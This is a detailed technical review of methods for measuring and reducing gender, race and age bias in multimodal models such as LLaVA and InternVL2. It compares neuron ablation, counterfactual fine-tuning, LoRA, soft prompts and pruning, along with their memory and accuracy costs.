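At full strength, LLaVA lost 20% of its MME score and InternVL2 lost 10%. Most of InternVL2's loss was in the reasoning part of the test, where its score fell by a quarter. Pushing the neurons below zero was far worse. Doing this to all of InternVL2's gender neurons cut its score on the perception part from 1,647 to 524.

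The gain for LLaVA at 0.6 is modest. Gaps disappeared for one of 14 occupations, two of 15 skills and three of 14 traits. Differences in set-up can change the score by more than that. An and colleagues found gaps in 71% of skills for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Girrbach and colleagues had found them in 95%.

The improvement also probably didn't come from switching off the gender neurons. As a control, An and colleagues switched off random neurons in CLIP's image encoder instead. At full strength, gender MaxSkew (times 100) was 10.6 with random neurons off and 10.5 with gender neurons off. The unmodified encoder scored 18.8 or 21.9, depending on the table. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from passing the image through the autoencoder. The reconstruction loses a lot of information. When it fully replaced CLIP's image features, accuracy on a simple ten-class image test fell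 from 99.5% to 59.1%. Rankings based on vaguer features may be less skewed because they depend less on the image.

In the same control comparison, switching off age neurons lowered age MaxSkew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random neurons. Switching off race neurons lowered racial MaxSkew to 43.5, compared with 57.6 for random neurons.

InternVL2 shows a similar pattern for gender. On questions about ambiguous pictures, where the right answer is often "can't tell", switching off gender neurons at full strength raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.9% on gender and from 43.1% to 48.5% on age. The supplement gives the same two results for switching off age neurons. Either the researchers copied the figures by mistake or the choice between gender and age neurons made no difference.

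Gender also remained easy to detect afterwards. A classifier identified it 95.9% of the time from the original features, 95.2% from the mixed features and 92.7% from the reconstruction. An and colleagues argue that the signal no longer lies along one fixed direction, because different images activate different neurons. But a language model can detect gender without a fixed direction. DebiasLens can lower bias scores, but it offers little evidence that gender bias is located in a few neurons of the image encoder.

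The method also complicates the *Freeze and Reveal* finding about CLIP. In the smaller ViT-B/16, editing the text encoder lowered MaxSkew on stereotype queries from 32.5 to 8.1, while editing the image encoder lowered it only to 18.3. In the larger ViT-L/14, editing the image encoder worked better, lowering MaxSkew from 30.0 to 11.2, compared with 21.2 for the text encoder. Editing both encoders gave results between the two in the smaller model and mostly in the larger one. Since the better encoder to edit varies even between versions of CLIP, neither can be called the general source of its bias.

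### Different objectives on the same images

Comparing how models were originally trained might show where the bias comes from if examining parts of a finished model can't. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) compares image models that learned without labels or captions. Some were trained with discriminative objectives, to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture, and others with generative objectives, to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture.

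To measure bias, they used an association test. It takes two groups of pictures, such as men and women, and two sets of attribute pictures, such as careers and families. For the vector w of each person, the test computes

$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

which is positive if the person's picture is closer to the career pictures A than to the family pictures B. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of s over everyone:

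$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

If s averages 0.04 for men and 0.01 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then d is 0.6 and men are more closely associated with careers. A d of zero means there is no difference, and a negative d means women are more closely associated with careers.

The table shows four of the 15 tests for the five models that, according to Brinkmann and colleagues, were trained on the same photo collection, ImageNet-21k. DINO and MSN have discriminative objectives, and the other three have generative ones.

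| Test | DINO | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European vs Native Americans, pleasant vs unpleasant | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −1.32 | −1.15 |
| Light vs dark skin, pleasant vs unpleasant | −0.13 | −1.09 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| Men vs women, career vs family | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Flowers vs insects, pleasant vs unpleasant | −0.12 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

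DINO associated European Americans with pleasant pictures, while MAE associated Native Americans with them. The skin-tone results also have opposite signs for the two kinds of objective. Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate the reversal with MAE and MoCo, but their table gives both models negative scores on the Native American test, and MoCo was trained on a smaller dataset. Other associations appeared in every model, including men with careers and Arab Muslims with unpleasant pictures. The researchers infer that these come from the training photographs.

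On average, the discriminative models had fewer significant biases. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reconstruct pictures must learn whatever patterns they contain, including social ones, while a model trained only to recognise altered versions of the same picture can ignore more of them. This is still a hypothesis, because they tested only three models of each kind. The models also differ in more than their objectives, and the researchers took vectors from a different layer in each model, based on which was reported to work best.

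People strongly prefer flowers to insects, so the test in the last row of the table should give a clearly positive score, but four of the five models scored negative. These models were never given words such as "pleasant", and their vectors may group the attribute pictures by colour or texture rather than by meaning. If so, some of the opposite "biases" may reflect different ways of encoding images, not opposite associations with social groups.

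One experiment changed the data and held each objective fixed. The researchers used an image generator to make 159,393 altered ImageNet pictures, for instance by replacing a man with a woman, and trained each model on them for one further pass. The career-and-family score fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in BEiT, barely changed in MoCo (1.41 to 1.39) and rose slightly in MAE (0.59 to 0.64). When they trained MoCo and MAE from scratch on the original and altered pictures together, MoCo's score fell from 1.25 to 1.04 and MAE's again rose by 0.05. MAE's rises are small enough to be noise, but the altered pictures don't help every model equally.

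### Different data under the same objective

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested 131 CLIP models, with 102 million to 5 billion parameters, that between them used 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. Each model took 26 association tests on how closely it linked groups of people or things with pleasantness, using images, text or one of each. This gave 3,406 effect sizes, which the researchers explained with a regression:

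$$d=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\,\text{architecture}+\beta_3\,\text{dataset}+\beta_4\log(\text{dataset size})+\ldots$$

The remaining terms allow for differences between kinds of test. Each β is the change in bias that goes with one factor when the others stay the same. Only the dataset had a significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with "person". Effect sizes were higher than this baseline by 0.31 for the MetaCLIP datasets, 0.33 for LAION, 0.35 for OpenAI's original CLIP data and 0.61 for DFN. DFN's makers used a neural network to select image-text pairs that would make the trained model more accurate. Selecting for accuracy seems to have increased bias, perhaps because nobody checked how the selected pairs portrayed different groups.

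The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. All of Ghate and colleagues' models used CLIP's contrastive framework, so their regression ranks the dataset above architecture and size but can't compare it with the objective. Their finding on architecture is also limited, since all but 17 of the 131 image encoders were transformers. Brinkmann and colleagues varied the objective and, in their main comparison, kept the data the same. Both the dataset and the objective can matter, but neither study measured which matters more.

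Part of DFN's 0.61 may reflect its models' better understanding of pictures. Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, where a strong association is harmless and even correct. Scores on these tests rose with general ability, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. In the tests about people, the link with ability was less consistent. Racial bias rose with ability when the test used only images (a correlation of 0.35), but most correlations for race and age were not significant. In two of the gender comparisons, more capable models associated men more closely with pleasantness, contrary to the usual association of women with pleasantness.

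The studies do disagree about the effect of model size. Brinkmann and colleagues found weaker biases in larger versions of iGPT and MAE, while Ghate and colleagues found no effect. Their study is stronger evidence because it is larger, though it measured something slightly different. Ghate and colleagues counted associations opposite to human ones as negative, while Brinkmann and colleagues averaged the strength of associations regardless of direction.

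LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so it may inherit the effects of OpenAI's data and contrastive training. However, these studies do not cover the text used to train LLaVA's language model.

### What instruction tuning and preference training add

After its parts are trained separately, a multimodal language model goes through visual instruction tuning and sometimes preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. There is little evidence on how these stages affect social bias. The most detailed analysis concerns modality bias, the tendency to rely on text instead of the image.

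Chen and Li measured modality bias by comparing how much more likely the target answers become with and without the image. They found little bias in models before instruction tuning, but it grew during that stage. They then examined direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probability of the preferred answers rose more without the image than with it.

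The encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Chen and Li froze the image encoder while training LLaVA-NeXT, general performance fell but modality bias developed in nearly the same way. They blame the training objective, which rewards a likely answer whether the likelihood comes from the image or the text. In support of this, penalizing the text-only gain during instruction tuning reduced errors in 100 image descriptions from 155 to 121. Growth in the text-only gain is weaker evidence on its own, because instruction tuning also teaches a model the format and style of good answers, which makes the target text likelier with or without an image.

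A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gained more from the image during preference training than LLaVA did. Chen and Li think its stronger image encoder is the likely reason, but the two models also have different language models and training histories. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces modality bias back to the language model's own statistical tendencies.

None of this measures how models treat men and women, and a rise in modality bias need not bring a rise in social bias.

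The audit offers only suggestive, mixed evidence on whether preference training increases social bias. LLaVA-RLHF-13B, which had preference training, showed significant gender gaps in 90% of traits and 53% of occupations, while every other model in the LLaVA-1.5 family had gaps in fewer than 40% of occupations. People may prefer stereotyped answers, and the training may have passed this preference on. But on skills, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF looked far less biased than LLaVA-1.5-7B.

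In these comparisons, Girrbach and colleagues tested finished models rather than the same model just before and after preference training, so any other difference in data or training could explain the scores. Preference training may also have changed how consistent the answers are, which affects this score.

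## What does full fine-tuning achieve, and what does it cost?

Full fine-tuning continues training a finished model and updates all of its weights. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four models this way on counterfactual images, and all four became fairer on a separate set of real faces, though by very different amounts. The training took little computing time, but the method needs a lot of memory and specially made data, and it can damage a model's other abilities.

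### Why balanced images help

Plain fine-tuning keeps the ordinary next-token loss but changes the data. Each training example consists of an image, a question about the person and the correct label as the answer, and every label appears about equally often with every group.

Suppose a model gives the word "nurse" a probability of 0.9 when the image shows a female nurse and 0.5 when it shows a male nurse. If half the nurses in the training images are men, the average loss on that word is (0.11 + 0.69)/2 = 0.40. A model that gives 0.7 to both has a loss of 0.36, so training favours equal treatment. If nine in ten of the nurses were women, the unequal model would have the lower loss, at 0.16.

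The loss also pushes harder where the model is doing worse. Write s for the raw score that the model gives the correct token before it converts scores into probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=P-1$$

so each male nurse pushes the score up with a strength of 0.5 and each female nurse with a strength of 0.1. Cheng and colleagues also designed a reweighted loss that exaggerates this difference.

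### Making the images

Cheng and colleagues' dataset, CMSC, has 48,134 training images and 12,019 test images, each with one of 18 labels. Five labels concern personality (such as "pleasant" and "belligerent"), six concern responsibility ("career", "family", "weapon user") and seven concern education ("university", "bad student"). The researchers wrote a scene description for each label. The one for "science" includes a lab coat and a laboratory. Each description has 28 versions, one for each combination of gender, age and race.

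The researchers first used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make a base picture for each combination of gender and age. Generating a new picture for every race would also have changed the pose, clothes and background, so they used prompt-to-prompt editing. This technique changes one word of the prompt but reuses the generator's attention maps, which link words to regions of the picture. For example, it can change a picture of a White scientist into one of a Black scientist in the same laboratory. After generating 100 images per prompt, the researchers used CLIP to remove those that didn't match the description, and three experts voted to remove poor or unsafe ones. If the results were bad for one group, they discarded the whole set. The filtering removed about 80% of the images.

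*SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar process on a larger scale, but only for occupations. It combined 260 occupations with pairs of attributes drawn from gender, race and physical characteristics such as "old" or "tattooed". Of 5,408,000 generated images, it kept 170,832, or about 3%, covering 158 occupations. In a manual check, 90.8% of images matched their captions before the last filter and 97.5% after it.

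Filtering can't add images the generator can't produce. In the samples Howard and colleagues inspected, Stable Diffusion never produced a male midwife or a male maid. Their last filter keeps a set of race and gender variations only if CLIP recognises the intended gender in all 12 images, so it would reject sets with this fault. The dataset may therefore lack counterexamples to some of the strongest stereotypes. For the prompt "football player", the generator also drew White, Black and Latino people playing American football and people of the other three races playing soccer.

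CMSC holds the scene fixed only across races, because it uses separate base pictures for men and women, and for young and old people. Some education labels also have different descriptions for different ages. For "university", Cheng and colleagues asked for a young person on a campus lawn with a laptop, but for an old person with worn-out clothing and calloused hands, so the age-balanced images differ in much more than age. Chen and colleagues, who edit faces in real photographs, say that fully synthetic images may differ from real ones in ways that affect a model.

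### Results on four models

On CMSC's own test images, plain fine-tuning cut average MaxSkew by 0.68 for LLaVA-7B and 0.52 for Bunny-8B (1.42 to 0.90), but by only 0.08 for LLaVA-13B (0.54 to 0.46) and Qwen-VL-7B (1.10 to 1.02). MinSkew, the score for the most disadvantaged group, improved by 0.7 to 0.9 in every model except LLaVA-13B, where it rose only from −1.67 to −1.51.

This test probably overstates how much the method reduces bias. Each image has a correct label and the images are balanced, so a model that labelled them all correctly would have a Skew of zero. But the images for "career" and "earning money" both show a person in a suit at a desk with a laptop, and an untrained model has no way to tell them apart. Some of the improvement may come from learning the labels.

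FairFace is a better test because its real photographs show faces without such scenes. It has no labels for social concepts either, so Cheng and colleagues used the labels from SocialCounterfactuals. The table gives MinSkew, then MaxSkew, for plain fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on SocialCounterfactuals | Tuned on CMSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.88 / 0.65 | −1.78 / 0.54 | −1.02 / 0.49 |
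| LLaVA-13B | −3.36 / 0.59 | −1.79 / 0.41 | −1.31 / 0.41 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | −1.63 / 0.85 | −1.82 / 0.77 | −1.39 / 0.69 |
| Bunny-8B | −1.14 / 0.53 | −1.10 / 0.47 | −1.00 / 0.42 |

LLaVA-7B's MinSkew rose from −2.88 to −1.02, which means that a group went from getting a label at 6% of its fair rate to 36%. This is a large improvement but still far from fair. Bunny, which started out fairest on MinSkew, went only from 32% to 37%.

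CMSC gave better results than SocialCounterfactuals for all four models, although the two were practically equal on LLaVA-13B's MaxSkew. CMSC used about a third as many training images and no occupation labels. Cheng and colleagues report in their introduction a reduction for LLaVA-7B of 64% with CMSC and 30% with SocialCounterfactuals, but the MinSkew figures in the table give 65% and 38%.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to CMSC's wider range of concepts. The two datasets also differ in their generators and prompts, but another experiment supports the explanation. Tuning Qwen-VL on the personality images alone worsened its MinSkew on FairFace from −1.63 to −3.16, and tuning it on the responsibility images alone worsened it to −3.47. The rate for the most disadvantaged group fell from about 20% of its fair rate to 3 or 4%. Training on all 18 concepts avoided this, although it also used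 more images. Narrow counterfactual data can evidently make a model less fair on questions the data doesn't cover.

General ability barely changed. Across three benchmarks (VQAv2, MMBench and TextVQA), the largest loss after tuning on CMSC was 0.8 points, for LLaVA-13B on VQAv2. The figures for Qwen-VL are doubtful because its three scores are the same to two decimal places whichever dataset it was tuned on, which is very unlikely for two separate training runs.

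### Memory and time

Running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB of memory for the weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, and training takes far more. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated the memory needed to train with Adam, the most common optimiser, in mixed precision, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 7 billion parameters |
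|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Second copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Activations, the intermediate results kept for computing gradients, take additional memory. For the text model OPT-13B, the rule gives 208 GB, while *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) lists a total of 239 GB.

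The 32-bit copy of the weights matters particularly for debiasing because the learning rates are so low. At the rate used for LLaVA, 5 × 10⁻⁷, Adam changes a weight by about that much per step. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart, about thirty times the size of that change. Without the 32-bit copy, rounding would erase the update at every step and the weight would stay the same.

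Full fine-tuning can use less memory than the conventional 16 bytes per parameter, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. *M+Adam* (2026) lists recipes that need 8 to 10 bytes, or 56 to 70 GB for this model. The one that uses the least memory drops the 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds up or down at random, so that tiny changes are preserved on average.

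At 112 GB, the model doesn't fit on one 80 GB GPU. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method divides everything in the table among several GPUs, so with eight, each holds 14 GB. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) instead moves the 32-bit numbers to the computer's ordinary memory, leaving at most 28 GB on the GPU.

Computing time is a much smaller obstacle than memory. Cheng and colleagues write that retraining a full model is "less practical" with billions of parameters, but their runs took about 18 GPU hours each on eight A800s, or a little over two hours of actual time. At $2 per GPU hour, each run would cost $36. The runs were short because the dataset is small, but using fewer images wouldn't reduce the 112 GB of memory needed.

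Memory is therefore the main constraint for someone with a single GPU. On a server with eight GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter model fits comfortably, and memory becomes a problem only for larger models. A 34-billion-parameter model needs 544 GB, or 68 GB per GPU, which is too much for the 40 GB A800s used in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*.

### The learning rate

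The small losses on general benchmarks depend on a very low learning rate. When Cheng and colleagues raised Bunny's rate from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, its MinSkew on FairFace improved from −1.07 to −0.86, but its score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, fell from 65.2% to 41.1%. (The figure of −1.07 matches their result on SocialCounterfactuals for the full method, which combines the reweighted loss with resampling of the training images, so this experiment probably didn't use plain fine-tuning.)

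Adam's update shows why the rate matters so much. Write η for the learning rate, m for the running average of a weight's gradient and v for that of its square. Each step changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction is rarely much larger than 1, so η roughly limits each step. Over 1,000 steps, a weight of 0.02 can move by about 0.5% of its value at the low rate and by 25% at the high one. Nothing in the counterfactual data rewards reading a street sign, so the loss doesn't register when these movements damage that ability.

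Small movements do disproportionately little harm. Suppose the original model is close to a minimum of its general loss, and let Δ be the total change in its weights. Then, approximately,

$$L_{new}(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_{new}(\theta)+g^{\top}\Delta,\qquad L_{general}(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_{general}(\theta)+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and H is the curvature of the general loss. The benefit grows in proportion to the change, but the damage grows with its square. A change one tenth as large keeps a tenth of the benefit and does a hundredth of the damage. Bunny's results fit this pattern loosely. The higher rate gave about four times the improvement in MinSkew, while the loss on TextVQA grew from 0.1 points to 24.

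The low learning rate achieves only a small part of the debiasing that the high one does. Bunny's MinSkew corresponded to 32% of the fair rate for the most disadvantaged group before tuning, 34% after tuning at the low learning rate, and 42% at the high one. Better data can make up some of the difference, since plain fine-tuning on CMSC reached 37% with TextVQA still at 65.2%.

The choice may also be less stark than these two settings suggest. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained the text model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Compared with the run that scored best on the new task, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1 point lower on that task but kept 9 points more of the model's general ability. Smaller batches help because the model takes more small steps in each pass through the data. One of their rules is to set a limit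 on lost ability and pick the setting with the largest gain within it. Cheng and colleagues in effect set that limit near zero, and they report no search over batch size.

Developers have to find the right learning rate by trial. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the learning rate depends on the model and the task, and its tests don't establish a rate that is safe for every model and task. Cheng and colleagues settled on 5 × 10⁻⁷ for LLaVA, 10⁻⁶ for Qwen-VL and 10⁻⁷ for Bunny, a tenfold range. Trying five rates on one model would take about 90 GPU hours, plus the time for benchmark tests after each run.

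Another safeguard is to train the model to keep its existing abilities. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, mixed general text into the training data and penalised changes to the model's original output probabilities. In Qwen text models, this preserved general knowledge without hindering new learning. For debiasing, the penalty would have to apply only to unrelated inputs, because on pictures of people it would help preserve the model's stereotypes. Keeping the original 7-billion-parameter model in memory for comparison would take another 14 GB.

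### Data and separate copies

Generating the data can take far more computing than the fine-tuning. Howard and colleagues used up to 256 specialised processors to generate SocialCounterfactuals. CMSC's test set alone required generating more than 50,000 images, and at the same rejection rate its training set would have required about 200,000, with experts checking the results.

Because SocialCounterfactuals is public, this work doesn't have to be repeated by anyone content with the existing labels. Adding a new attribute means starting again, and sometimes isn't possible. Howard and colleagues tried religion but left it out because Stable Diffusion drew Christians, atheists and agnostics almost identically and distinguished the other groups mainly by race. They also dropped personality traits because the generator depicted them badly. Cheng and colleagues later included five personality labels,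 using a newer generator and longer descriptions such as "a friendly smile, a relaxed posture".

Full fine-tuning also changes every weight, so each debiased version of a 7-billion-parameter model is another 14 GB file. A company that wanted separate versions for hiring, medicine and education would need to store 42 GB and load a different model for each. If the developer released a better base model, the company would have to repeat the training and the search for a learning rate. LoRA avoids storing full copies by training only small added matrices, though Cheng and colleagues found it less effective on LLaVA-7B.

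## Can LoRA, soft prompts or pruning do the same for less?

In multimodal models, LoRA has reduced social bias less than full fine-tuning has, but it needs about a sixth of the memory and has done less damage to other abilities. Soft prompts reduced bias the most but ruined the models, while pruning did poorly at both reducing bias and preserving other abilities. Most of this evidence comes from one experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, so its settings matter a good deal.

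### What each method changes

A large weight matrix W in a language model may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. At a rank r of 128, training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 128 = 1.05 million numbers, or 6.25% of the original 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model's behavior. BA can change W along only 128 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can use all 4,096.

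Girrbach and colleagues attached rank-128 adapters to every linear layer in the language model's transformer blocks. In InternVL2-8B, this reduces the number of trained parameters from 6.98 billion to 302 million. With the Adam optimiser, at 16 bytes per trained parameter, the adapters take 4.8 GB of memory. The frozen weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take another 14 GB, so the total is about 19 GB plus activations, compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports peak memory use of 21.5 GB for training an 8-billion-parameter text model with LoRA at rank 32. The finished rank-128 adapter takes about 0.6 GB to store, compared with 14 GB for a full copy of the model.

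A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors, each the size of a word vector. Girrbach and colleagues placed 20 of them at the start of the input, before the image, for a total of 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trained numbers. The vectors don't correspond to real words, but they can influence every later token in every layer. Training them still requires passing gradients back through the whole model, so each step takes nearly as much computation as with LoRA.

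Pruning deletes parts of the model. To choose which parts, Girrbach and colleagues estimated how important each weight w is to a loss L:

$$I(w)=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,w\right|$$

Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w times the gradient. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.5 has an importance of 0.01. The researchers calculated this once for a bias loss and once for errors on MME, and subtracted one from the other:

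$$I(w)=I^{\text{MME}}(w)-I^{\text{bias}}(w)$$

The researchers first removed the parts with the lowest scores, which matter a lot for bias and little for general ability. They removed whole attention heads and whole feed-forward channels, between 10% and 50% of them.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, it doesn't show whether removing a weight would raise or lower the bias loss. Removing the weight in the example would lower the loss by 0.01. If its gradient were −0.5, removing it would raise the loss by 0.01, but its importance would be the same. Pruning can therefore delete weights that were keeping bias down. The formula also considers one weight at a time, so it is a poor guide to the effect of removing a tenth of the network at once.

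### Five models compared

Girrbach and colleagues tried these methods on LLaVA-1.5-13B, two 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6 (built on Vicuna and Mistral), MobileVLM-7B and InternVL2-8B. For full fine-tuning, they updated the language model's transformer blocks but not the image encoder. They trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations from their audit and tested on the other half, with different question wordings and images. All the trained methods use the same loss, which pushes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 0.5 each.

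The table shows averages over the five models. The bias columns give the share of test items with a significant gap between men and women. The benchmark columns give the original score in the first row and the relative change below it.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 86% | 48% | 56% | 0.60 | 1,774 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
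| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% | +23% | −14% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% | +2% | −5% |
| Soft prompt | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% | −2% | −22% |
| Pruning, 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% | −32% | −19% |
| Pruning, 20% | 62% | 46% | 47% | −44% | −28% | −35% | −28% |
| Pruning, 30% | 52% | 44% | 35% | −54% | −42% | −48% | −41% |
| Pruning, 40% | 30% | 34% | 24% | −69% | −48% | −43% | −50% |
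| Pruning, 50% | 42% | 28% | 31% | −92% | −51% | −58% | −73% |
| Debiasing instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% | −11% | −4% |

LoRA achieved 60% to 90% of full fine-tuning's reduction in bias, depending on the category. Its drops in score were about 40% as large as full fine-tuning's on MMBench, a third as large on SEED-Bench-2 and 80% as large on MME. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions, scores instead rose after full fine-tuning. But the original models got only 26% right, about the same as guessing on questions with four options, so the rise is weak evidence that they improved.

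The bias scores are based on few items. Testing ten traits on five models gives 50 combinations, and 28 of them still had a significant gap after LoRA, compared with 19 after full fine-tuning. For skills the counts were 11 and 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends mostly on traits and occupations, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

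Soft prompts had the lowest bias scores by far, but the average MME score fell from 1,774 to 762. MME has two questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and gives extra credit for getting both right. A model that always answered "yes" would score 700. The soft prompts seem to have brought the models close to that level, and a model that gives every face the same answer has no gender gap. The models kept some visual ability, still averaging 0.39 on SEED-Bench-2, but the damage probably explains much of why their bias scores were so low.

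Pruning was worse than full fine-tuning in nearly every respect. Removing 10% of the language model left more bias in all three categories than full fine-tuning did and lowered the MMBench score more, while the MME score fell by about the same amount. Girrbach and colleagues write that heavier pruning lowers bias, but the pattern is irregular. Pruning 20% left more bias than pruning 10% in every category, and pruning 50% left more than pruning 40% for traits and occupations. One possible reason is that the importance score lacks a direction. Another is that the shared loss doesn't compare men with women. A weight counts as important for "bias" if it makes the model answer "yes" or "no" confidently, which the model also needs to do for ordinary questions.

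### LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL2-8B

The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning worked best on InternVL2-8B, the most capable and most biased of the five. It halved that model's bias score for traits and almost eliminated its bias on skills and occupations. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased at the start, LoRA increased the bias score and full fine-tuning increased it more.

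Girrbach and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be too aggressive for models with little bias. Another explanation is that training made the answers less variable, which raises this bias score. The loss pulls every "yes" probability towards 0.5. If that cut the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.02, the smallest detectable gap would fall from about 0.009 to about 0.002, and the number of significant gaps could rise even as the gaps shrank. Comparing the average gap size before and after training would show whether this happened.

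Either way, a developer can't assume that a recipe that worked on InternVL2-8B will help another model.

### Did LoRA get a fair trial?

Girrbach and colleagues trained LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, 0.0001, using plain gradient descent. The same rate produces much smaller changes with LoRA. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η for the learning rate. The first step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so A has no gradient yet and only B moves. With α equal to r, as in this experiment, the change in W is

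$$\Delta W=-\eta\,G A^{\top}A$$

With the default starting values in PEFT, a widely used LoRA library, this first step lowers the loss by only about 1% as much as a step of full fine-tuning does. LoRA training speeds up as B grows.

LoRA can match full fine-tuning if its learning rate is higher, at least in a small text model. Ferrara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on answers signed with first names, using simulated annotators who favoured names associated with women and with Black people. Ordinary preference training made the model strongly prefer those names. With full fine-tuning, a corrected version removed 90% of the gender shift and 79% of the racial shift. LoRA removed 93% and 84% at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, but only 72% and 55% at forty times. These are single runs, and they didn't test LoRA at the same rate as full fine-tuning, but the results show that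 adapters of rank 32 have enough capacity for this kind of correction.

LoRA's capacity doesn't seem to be a problem in a newer multimodal model either. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), which tests simple visual perception rather than bias, LoRA and full fine-tuning both raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by more than 60 points, and LoRA scored only slightly lower.

The equal learning rates are less of a problem than they first appear, because Girrbach and colleagues let slow methods train for longer. Training ended when the loss had stayed below 0.05 for ten steps in a row, or after 20,000 steps. An and colleagues later reran the same methods as baselines for DebiasLens, their method for switching off "social neurons". They don't name the model in their table of compute use, but the parameter counts match InternVL2-8B exactly. Full fine-tuning took 0.02 GPU hours (about a minute) and LoRA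 took 0.32 (about 19 minutes). The model needed 0.31 seconds for a single answer, so LoRA can't have run for more than about 4,000 steps. If An and colleagues kept the original stopping rule, LoRA reached the target loss well before the 20,000-step limit.

Too little training therefore probably doesn't explain LoRA's weaker results, at least on InternVL2-8B. LoRA may have fitted the training questions equally well but generalized less well to new traits and occupations.

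Training fewer parameters doesn't necessarily save time. The soft prompt had only 0.08 million parameters but took the longest to train, at 1.72 GPU hours. LoRA's advantage is in memory and storage, though the memory saving depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent keeps no running averages, so full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 28 GB for 16-bit weights and gradients, compared with about 15 GB for LoRA.

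The comparison may also exaggerate the damage from full fine-tuning. Girrbach and colleagues' models lost 24% on MMBench, but LLaVA-7B lost less than one point when Cheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on counterfactual images. Updating all the weights therefore need not be so harmful. The two experiments differ in optimiser, learning rate, data and loss, so we can't tell which of these caused the larger drop.

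### LoRA on LLaVA-7B

Cheng and colleagues also tried LoRA. On their synthetic test images, LLaVA-7B had an average MaxSkew of 1.48 before training, 0.99 with LoRA, 0.81 with plain full fine-tuning and 0.56 with their own method, which adds a reweighted loss and resampling.

These runs aren't clearly comparable, because Cheng and colleagues don't give the LoRA run's rank, learning rate or loss. If it used the plain loss, the right comparison is with 0.81, and LoRA achieved 72% of full fine-tuning's reduction. If it used their own loss and resampling, the right comparison is with 0.56, and LoRA achieved 53%. The 0.56 figure is doubtful, because their main results give 0.73 for the same method, model and dataset. If LoRA ran at the learning rate they chose for full fine-tuning, 5 × 10⁻⁷, it may have learned very little in the time available.

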